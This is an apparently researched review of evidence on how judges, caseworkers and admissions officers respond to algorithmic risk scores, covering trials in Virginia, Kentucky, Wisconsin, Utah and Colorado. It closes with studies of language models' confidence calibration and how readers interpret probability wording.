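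The instrument still raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. The increase would have been about 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. *Young and Dangerous*, a law review article, argues that risk instruments lead to longer sentences for young offenders than for older ones who committed the same crime, contrary to centuries of legal doctrine. Virginia's results support the narrower claim that the instrument moved sentences in that direction but judges prevented much of the effect.

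Stevenson and Doleac also argue that studies like the one in New York may have overestimated judges' prediction errors, because reluctance to jail young defendants can look like a failure to see their risk. The warning is fair, but this reluctance can't explain all of the errors. When Rambachan and Ludwig let each New York judge's threshold vary with the defendant's age and race, five of 25 judges still failed their test for prediction errors.

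### Departures by race

Among defendants with the same guideline-recommended sentence, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk. The instrument didn't use race. Most of the gap came from four of its inputs: earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status.

Judges' departures added to this disadvantage. Among people above the cut-off with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants. According to the appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than comparable defendants with the same score, while people under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter.

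Racial differences in reconviction risk among defendants with the same score explain little of the racial gap in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that the gap hardly changed when they added a risk prediction that took race into account. Judges may have overestimated the risk of Black defendants or been less willing to show them mercy.

The instrument had no detectable effect on the statewide racial gap in sentences, though the 2019 estimates could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the courts that seemed to respond most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because those courts may have differed in other ways.

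### Fading use and modest predictions

The tick had its strongest effect in the first two years. In most later periods, the difference in sentences at the cut-off was small enough to be due to chance. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Judges may have paid attention to the instrument at first because of training and novelty. They may also have tried it and found it of little use. Its AUC was 0.579, not much better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more elaborate model with more information, and its AUC was only 0.591. They suspect prediction is hard because everyone in the sample had committed a fairly minor, nonviolent felony, which leaves few easy comparisons.

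The instrument performed much better in the sentencing commission's own 2012 check, which found that 12% of lower-risk drug offenders reoffended, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. If the two groups were equally large, those rates alone would imply an AUC of about 0.70. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but developers' studies of other instruments have also tended to report better results.

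The score's AUC is only 0.579, so judges have good reason not to give it much weight. Still, in the appendix's simulations, incarceration among eligible people falls by 19 percentage points if every low-risk person avoids jail and prison, and by 7 points if those facing prison serve a year in jail instead. The 2024 article concludes that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

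### Kentucky's short-lived increase in release

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to use risk assessment when deciding on pretrial release. The state adopted the PSA in 2013, and its supreme court ordered judges to speed up the release of people with low or moderate scores. Judges who set cash bail instead had to give a written reason. According to Garrett and Monahan, some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger", which does not show whether they misread the score, disbelieved it or never looked at it. One prosecutor expressed his opposition with bumper stickers that read "Catch and release is for fish not felons".

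In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than 1.5 million Kentucky criminal cases from 2009 to 2016 to see what changed after the law took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were returning to their old habits.

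The effect on release itself was even less durable. Garrett and Monahan, summarizing her results, report that by 2015 the overall release rate was lower than before the law. The share of people released without bail can rise without raising the overall rate, because some who would once have paid bail to go home may now go home without paying. The adoption of the PSA had a similar effect, with releases rising briefly and then declining. Missed court dates increased over the whole period, while arrests of people awaiting trial hardly changed.

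Judges across the state had the same law and instrument, but release rates were much more likely to fall in urban areas than elsewhere. A general inability to understand the scores would explain that difference only if urban judges understood them less well. Local habits, jail space or political pressure seem more likely causes, though the release rates don't show which.

The regional differences also complicate the evidence on race. Garrett and Monahan report that Stevenson detected no effect on racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac later wrote that the early pretrial research had found a wider racial gap, mostly because some regions adopted the instrument more than others. Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows. A rural region has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. Every group starts with a release rate of 60%. The rural judges then raise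 their rate to 70% for both groups, while the city judges keep theirs at 60%. Statewide, 66% of white defendants and 62% of Black defendants are now released, although no judge treats the two groups differently.

Some judges, however, seem to have treated Black and white defendants with the same risk rating differently. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to reject a recommendation to release defendants rated moderate risk if they were Black than if they were white. The article credits Stevenson, but the study appears to be Alex Albright's *If you give a judge a risk score*, which examined Kentucky bail decisions. Stevenson, quoted in the article, attributes the difference to judges taking "moderate" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

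That would be a misreading of the label, but bail decisions can't confirm it, because the same pattern would appear if judges read the label correctly but required a lower risk before releasing a Black defendant. The pawn-shop experiment, which used a number without a label, also found a racial difference.

### Other states

The weak results in Virginia and Kentucky are consistent with the modest effects in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. Garrett and Monahan give further examples. Pennsylvania's parole board released people at roughly the same rate with or without machine-learning forecasts. In Chicago, a journalist's review of more than 1,500 cases found that judges went against a new pretrial instrument 85% of the time. They set bail for 98% of people charged with possessing a gun, although the instrument recommended it in only about 5% of those cases. Judges who respond so consistently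 to one charge seem more likely to be applying a policy on guns than to be confused by the scores.

New Jersey seems to be the exception. After it adopted the PSA statewide, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan suggest that judges there may have used the instrument more consistently because the state also gave them a framework for turning scores into decisions. But New Jersey was replacing its money bail system at the same time, so comparing its jail population before and after can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the bail change.

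## Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial can separate the effect of the PSA from the effects of other reforms, which a before-and-after comparison like New Jersey's cannot. The trial randomly selects which defendants' scores the judge receives, so any other differences between cases with and without a score, including in the charges and the bail law in force, are due to chance. A difference in decisions too large to be due to chance must come from giving the judge the score.

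Researchers at Harvard and other universities have run a series of randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with similar designs. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early report on the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, describes it as the first field experiment to give a judge PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases.

### Half of the cases in Dane County

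At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge decides whether a defendant must deposit cash to leave jail or can sign a "signature bond", a promise to return that costs nothing up front. The same judge received the PSA report, with its scores and a recommendation for one of these options, in about half of the cases and decided without it in the rest. The researchers calculated the recommendation for everyone, so they could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge had not seen it.

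Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
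| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it, and showing it to the judge raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). When shown the PSA, the judge set cash bail more often for people it rated unsuitable for release and less often for the others. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

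### Counting errors that nobody can see

To judge whether the changed decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error. A wrong release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new crime. An unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show the wrong releases but not the unnecessary bails, because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

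Randomisation gets around this. Because the two groups of defendants are alike on average, the same share of each would behave well if released. The judge either releases each of these people or sets bail unnecessarily. If the judge releases more of them with the score than without it, unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people.

| | Without the score | With the score |
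|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Released and came to court | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

If 800 of the 1,000 people in each group would have come to court when released, cases of unnecessary bail fell from 200 to 180. If 700 would have, they fell from 100 to 80. The true number is unknown, but the fall is 20 either way. Wrong releases also fell by 20, so the score prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

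In the real trial, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to their total. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and when men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants were analysed separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that seeing the PSA report made the judge better at choosing when to go against it.

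The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, but they could still have missed a small benefit. If the report moved 5.6% of decisions towards the recommendation, and 60% of those moves were improvements and the rest were errors, the overall error rate would fall by about one percentage point. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, depending on the outcome, although adjusting for defendants' characteristics can reduce it. The analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

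The method also requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing could change their behaviour, and that scores in earlier cases do not affect later decisions. A judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases might learn what a high-scoring record looks like and use that knowledge in the rest, which would make the two groups' decisions more alike. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this problem, and they cite evidence from the earlier report that is consistent with no such influence.

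### The PSA without a judge

No court in the trial let the PSA decide by itself, but the data provide some evidence of how well it would have done. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree matter for comparing them. The judge did not see the PSA report in 943 cases. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the record shows how these people behaved. In another 89, the judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released.

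Suppose that 50 of the 195 were arrested again. The PSA was right about those 50 and the judge about the other 145, so the judge was right 95 more times. If none of the 89 would have been arrested, the PSA was right about all of them and the judge's lead falls to six. If all of them would have been arrested, the lead rises to 184. The true difference lies between these limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such limits for the actual outcomes and used the second group of cases to narrow them.

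One analysis found that following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA report. The difference was particularly large for non-white defendants. There was generally no significant difference in wrong releases. For violent crime, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

The immediate reason is that the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the judge set it in about 25%. A rule that sets bail more often will usually set it more often when it is unnecessary. The recommendation depends on the cut-offs in the county's decision-making framework as well as on the scores, so this result does not prove that the scores rank defendants badly. The same scores with a more lenient framework would have led to fewer unnecessary recommendations of bail.

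The total error rate also contains a judgement about harm, because it counts an unnecessary bail as exactly as bad as a wrong release. Let w be the harm of an unnecessary bail divided by the harm of a wrong release. For a defendant with a probability p of causing trouble if released, cash bail reduces the expected harm only if p > w(1 − p), or

p > w / (1 + w).

With w = 1, the threshold is 50%. Hardly any defendant has a 50% chance of being arrested for violence, so cash bail imposed to prevent violence is nearly always an error by this measure. The harsher decision-maker is therefore bound to look worse.

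Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this by varying w. The data favoured the judge when w was at least 1.63 for missed court dates (a threshold of 62%) and at least 0.35 for violence (a threshold of 26%). Below those values the results were ambiguous, and the data did not clearly favour the PSA at any value tested. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail has a threshold of about 9%, so they can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the PSA would do better.

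These results do not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm. That study compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates, which tests only how well they rank defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison uses the recommendations as they stood, so it tests the ranking and the county's cut-offs together. A judge could rank defendants less accurately than the PSA and still make fewer unnecessary bail decisions.

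The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now-outdated language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They told it to set bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define "too high", so its answers depend on both its risk predictions and the threshold it applied.

Finally, they searched for a rule about when to show a judge the PSA. With new crime as the outcome, the best simple rule was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. This rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

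### Utah judges who saw only a file

The Utah trial took place in four counties where judges make the first bail decision without a hearing. The judge logs into an online system and reads the charges and the arresting officer's affidavit, a sworn explanation of the arrest that runs a paragraph or two. The judge can also search for the person's criminal record. No lawyer speaks, and the defendant is not present. Defendants were randomly assigned to have the PSA report included in the file or left out, and they stayed in the same group if police arrested them again.

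Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests, leaving out some defendants whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read. The table shows the judges' decisions as shares of all cases in each group, and how many people police arrested or cited within two years for a new offence that could lead to jail. The shares in the last row are 100% minus the other three.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Share of cases without the PSA | Share of cases with the PSA | New arrest without the PSA | New arrest with the PSA |
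|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release | Not release | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Cash bail | Release | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Cash bail | Not release | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

In the group where judges did not receive the report, the PSA recommended release without cash bail for about 66% of people, and judges set cash bail for about 80% of those people. In the group with the report, judges set cash bail for about 72% of the people recommended for release. With thousands of cases in each group, the eight-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA recommended against release without cash bail, judges granted it to about 15% of people in both groups.

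Utah's judges started out much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. The report raised agreement with the recommendation by a similar amount in both places, from about 42% to 48% in Utah and by 5.6 points in Dane County. Introducing the PSA may therefore reduce cash bail in one county and leave it unchanged in another, depending on how strict the judges were before.

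Some of the change in judges' decisions in Utah may have had nothing to do with the scores, because the PSA report also listed the events in the defendant's criminal record. Judges who did not receive the report had to look these up themselves, and may not always have done so. Judges with the report could have released some additional defendants because they learned that those defendants had no serious record, even if they ignored the scores. To separate the effects of the record and the scores, a trial would need a third group of judges who receive the record without the scores.

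### What the rearrest rates can show

Among people whom the PSA recommended for release and whose judges did not see the report, police rearrested 9.8% of those released and 14.0% of those given cash bail. This doesn't mean that cash bail led to more crime, because judges may have set bail for people whose affidavits described something worrying, and those people might have been rearrested more often whatever the judge decided. Time in jail, on the other hand, lowers the rearrest rate of the bail group, since people can't be arrested for a new crime in the community while they are locked up.

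When judges had the PSA report, they released a larger group, which probably included people they would otherwise have given cash bail. The difference between 9.8% and 11.8% therefore also does not show that the PSA made released people more dangerous.

The groups' overall rearrest rates can be compared fairly because people were assigned to the groups at random. Weighting the four rates by their shares gives an overall rearrest rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share of people released without cash bail was 18.3% without the PSA and 23.6% with it.

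The Dane County method for counting errors also works on these figures. Wrong releases rose from about 2.2% to 3.0% of all cases. Releases of people who stayed out of trouble rose from 16.1% to 20.6%, so unnecessary bails must have fallen by about 4.5 points. On this rough calculation, the decisions made with the PSA are preferable if an unnecessary bail is at least a fifth as bad as a wrong release.

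That improvement may have come from judges becoming more lenient, rather than from the report helping them tell safe people from risky ones. If the report's only effect was to add releases, about 16% of the additional people released were rearrested, much the same as for defendants in general, though this estimate is very uncertain.

### Equal scores, different effects

Imai and colleagues have a more basic objection to risk scores. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but to decide whether to set bail, the judge also needs to know what will happen if she sets it.

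They divide defendants into four types by what each person would do after each possible decision. In the invented example below, 100 people resemble defendant A and another 100 resemble defendant B.

| Type | Rearrested if released | Rearrested if given cash bail | People like A | People like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 55 | 50 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 30 | 5 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 10 | 35 |
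| Backlash | No | Yes | 5 | 10 |

In each group, 40 people would be rearrested if released, so an accurate instrument gives A and B the same 40% risk. With cash bail, the number rearrested would fall to 15 in A's group but rise to 45 in B's. Perhaps a few weeks in jail would end a violent quarrel involving A, while B would lose his job and start stealing after he got out.

The earlier rule for detention, p > D/H, assumed that detention would prevent the event. A more general version uses two probabilities, p₀ if the judge releases the person and p₁ if she sets bail. Bail is worthwhile only if

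(p₀ − p₁) × H > D.

Suppose cash bail does a fifth as much harm as a rearrest, so that D/H is 20%. Bail reduces A's risk by 25 points, which is more than the 20 needed to justify it. It increases B's risk by five points, so the judge should release him. A judge who looked only at the 40% score would treat both men the same way and make the wrong decision about one of them.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would account for the outcomes under every available decision. Their framework can also include regret. For example, someone may think it worse to set bail for a person who would not have been rearrested anyway than for a person whose rearrest it prevents, even though neither is rearrested afterwards.

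Nobody can see what the same person would do both after release and after bail, so even perfect records would not show how many people of each type there are. People like A could equally consist of 60 safe, 25 preventable and 15 hopeless people, with no backlash, and the two risks would still be 40% and 15%. Imai and colleagues therefore require that the values given to what happens after release and after bail can be added together, with neither depending on the other. Estimates of the two risks are then enough to choose the best decision.

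Estimating the second risk requires a strong assumption, because the trial randomised the PSA reports but not the judges' decisions about cash bail. The researchers must assume that, among people with the same information in their files, no other factor influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the materials the judges saw. They used a language model to turn the affidavits into data they could adjust for. The assumption could still fail if the data left out a detail that influenced the judges.

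Whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA depended on the values Imai and colleagues put into their calculations. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often the results favoured decisions made with the PSA report. Allowing for the effects of bail sometimes changed which decisions looked better, and sometimes how much cash bail the best simple rule would use.

The objection to ordinary risk scores is sound, but the paper offers a framework for triage scores without building one for any court, so no judge has yet had to interpret one. A triage score might be harder to use than the PSA because the judge would need to understand at least two probabilities and the difference between them.

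The four types suggest another reason a judge might override a score that she understands and believes. The judge who thought it counterproductive to jail people repeatedly charged with public nuisance may have accepted both their high scores and the harm of a missed hearing, but expected jail to change nothing in the long run, which would make p₁ about as high as p₀.

### How modest the effects are

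Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk instruments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion depends partly on which studies one trusts. They cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which instruments were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63). If half of defendants would otherwise be incarcerated, that ratio implies a fall to about 39%, which is not a small change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak.

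Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Dane County trial, the only field trial in their review. They are right to do so, although one county and one instrument are a narrow basis for generalising. The Utah results, published in June 2026, mostly support their conclusion. An eight-percentage-point change in the use of cash bail matters to the people who avoid it, but judges who saw a recommendation of release still set cash bail about 72% of the time.

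The review also states that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. In the 2024 analysis, judges agreed with the recommendations 70% of the time in cases where they had *not* seen the report. Agreement at that level is therefore weak evidence of deference. The 5.6-point increase is a better measure of the report's influence.

Neither trial found that judges routinely do what the instrument recommends, and in Virginia the effect of the recommendation faded over time. This is good evidence against over-reliance in that sense. Automation bias is harder to rule out, because it can affect some decisions even if a judge usually ignores the instrument. In Dane County, the report might have caused about as many errors as it corrected, leaving the error rate unchanged. The judge would then have relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others.

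### What a null result says about understanding

The Dane County result rules out a large improvement in the judge's decisions, at least by the researchers' measure of error. The judge probably didn't ignore the report, since agreement with it rose by more than chance can easily explain. But the researchers did not ask judges in either trial what they thought the scores meant.

A trial could produce a null result if a judge took a score of 4 to mean that the defendant would almost certainly get into trouble, and her mistakes in some cases offset useful corrections in others. It could also produce one if a judge read every score correctly but already knew the defendant's age and record, which are all that the PSA uses. Or the score might lead a judge to raise her estimate from 20% to 30% without changing her decision, because her threshold is 40%.

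Utah's judges released more people when they saw the PSA, but this positive result is just as ambiguous. The judges may have lowered their estimates of risk, or they may have felt safer releasing people when a recommendation was on file.

Future trials could narrow the explanations by asking judges, in a random selection of cases, to estimate the risk themselves before they rule. Writing down a number might itself make judges more careful, so some of the judges who give estimates should not see a score.

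## Risk scores in child welfare and admissions, and confidence statements by language models

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah recorded what judges decided after seeing a score, but not how they interpreted it. Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, discuss their cases in teams, so researchers could observe how they reacted to a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

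The teams read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether a caseworker should investigate. In the meetings, they discussed 207 reports and spent about 12 minutes on each. As part of a randomised trial, only some teams could see a risk score. The score, from 1 to 20, uses 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Teams with access had instructions to discuss the report first, then look at the score, then make a final decision.

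### A score of 12 out of 20

The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal at each score, which judges using the PSA seldom see. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. But the caseworkers talked only about the score. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. "I don't know what that means." Another team couldn't decide whether to investigate and looked up the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help them decide. A third caseworker called scores in the middle "useless".

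The scale ranks children, and each score covers about a twentieth of them. A 12 looks neutral because it is near the middle of the scale, where a child ranks above slightly more than half of the others. The chance of removal at that score is presumably at least 5% and well below 35%, so a team that wanted to investigate whenever the chance was above 3% would have had a clear reason to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues never heard a team set such a threshold. They suggest that caseworkers overlooked the rates, or that the rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to matter. If the rates were too similar, ignoring the difference between a 10 and a 12 would be reasonable.

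Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, mostly as confirmation of their own judgment. After one team had decided against investigating, they said a low score "makes sense" and "is nice". The researchers never heard anyone question a score that matched the team's view.

### Explaining away disagreement

Caseworkers who were surprised by a score usually looked for a fault in it. One team declined to investigate a report of neglect although the child had a risk score of 19. A caseworker argued that the boy did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

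Some of these explanations were sound. The instrument does not use the current report, so the score can't reflect an injury the child has just suffered. Caseworkers also knew whether a family was already seeing a social worker. Others were mistaken. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge, but the instrument does not use parents' criminal records. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training, though some admitted they had not read the materials.

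A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with that plan, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

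Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions to investigate, and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of an investigation being anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high for a child who scored 15 as for a child who scored 5. The lack of an association is also odd, because even teams that never looked at a score should investigate high-scoring children more often if they are judging the same risk. Perhaps they were instead judging whether the current report justified an investigation.

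The randomised comparison is better evidence of the score's effect. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones.

A trial in Northampton County found a larger response. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report on 4,752 referrals in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The Douglas County teams may have responded less because they had already stated an opinion before seeing the score. This is only a guess, since the decisions studied in the two counties also differed. Average effects elsewhere seem small. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk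 Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that adopting such instruments reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1% across 121 counties.

Distrust of a score can also be useful. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of child welfare hotline workers by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). The workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the jurors who read Wisconsin's general warning, they had some way to tell bad scores from good ones, probably by using other information about the family.

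### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested a different weakness of scores, which is that two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. They built two such models to predict, from past decisions, whether a highly selective American university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of facts, but one learned from a single year's applicants and the other from two years'. Their AUCs in one test were 0.87 and 0.88.

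The university converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in the 2022 round, and the average gap between differing scores was about two points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw.

Two models can give the same applicant different scores, and neither score is the true one. Suppose 20% of past applicants with top grades were admitted, and 10% of past engineering applicants were. Both figures are correct, and both apply to an engineering applicant with top grades. A model that relies more on grades will give her a higher score than one that relies more on her choice of subject. A confidence interval around either figure would not reveal this disagreement, because it reflects only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of past applicants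 in that group.

Of the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (standard error 0.33). Larger gaps between the two scores did not have consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the experiment rules out effects of more than about one percentage point. With an admission rate of 4%, an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out effects that would matter to applicants.

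Lee and colleagues also call the scores "consequential inputs", because admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. This doesn't follow, because the models predict admission decisions, so the rates would rise with the score even if nobody looked at it. The Dane County judge, similarly, often agreed with a PSA report without having seen it. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored small differences, which is sensible when a number is inexact. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

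The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off. In Virginia, falling just below a cut-off changed people's sentences. A choice between two equally good models could therefore do more harm in court. If the cut-off is 6 and a defendant scores 5 on one model and 7 on the other, the judge sees only one model's recommendation and can't tell that an equally good model would have recommended the opposite.

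### Whether a confident language model is right

The instruments used in courts, child welfare and admissions each predict one kind of event. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer questions about almost anything and give a percentage chance that each answer is correct. These percentages are calibrated if they match how often the model is right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions.

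One of the six sets resembles a risk instrument, because the true probabilities are known. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then gave the chance that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, gave 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%. The other six gave 66.5% when it was 52.8%. A good average can still hide errors at particular ranges. When the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models together gave 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

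ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, much like the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than the honest guesser. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, since the honest guesser is perfectly calibrated and still scores worse than the best models. But a model that knows more than the guesser and still scores worse must be stating badly wrong probabilities.

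Results in medicine are mixed. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models well calibrated in simulated oral exams. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted in a working primary care clinic, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was correct. According to the study, earlier research found the same of doctors.

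*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that models learn from text how people express confidence, but not how often that confidence is justified. A model may still contain information about its own accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers extracted a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from the models' internal activity and found it almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it much better calibrated.

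### What "likely" and "85% confident" mean to readers

A calibrated model can still mislead a reader who takes its words to mean a different probability. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what ten words mean when used to describe a medical risk. The table compares some of the answers with the average from earlier studies of people and with European guidance on describing side effects.

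| Word | People's average | European guidance | Averages of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2% to 6% |
| Common | 59% | 1% to 10% | 17% to 66% |
| Likely | 72% | None | 67% to 74% |
| Very likely | 84% | None | 77% to 90% |

The chatbots agree with people about what "likely" means, but the everyday meaning of a word can mislead when the word also has an official one. A patient who reads that a side effect is "common" and asks a chatbot what this means could be told 66%, when in the official guidance the word means at most 10%. Often she would get no number, because three of the four chatbots gave none at least three-quarters of the time unless the researchers insisted on one. They withheld a number more often when the illness was serious or the question sounded anxious.

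Averages also hide how much people differ, as they did for the labels that juvenile court staff read. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%. People also took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was more common, or when it was more serious but equally common.

Models can also use these words in unusual ways. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) calculated the average probability associated with each phrase in models' answers. For GPT-4o on science questions, the average was 74% for "I'm pretty sure" but 36% for "very likely". For an older model on medical questions, it was over 99% for "likely" but under 1% for "highly likely". Such extreme figures may come from a handful of answers, but a reader who gave the phrases their ordinary meaning would rank them in the wrong order.

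Percentages avoid this problem, but people can disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who regularly used chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

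The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants also saw a statement of high or low confidence, which in one version was 85% or 30%. They rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, on a scale starting at 1. The gap should have been far larger among participants who read 85% and 30% as the chance that the answer was correct and believed those figures. Participants may have misunderstood the confidence statement or not believed it.

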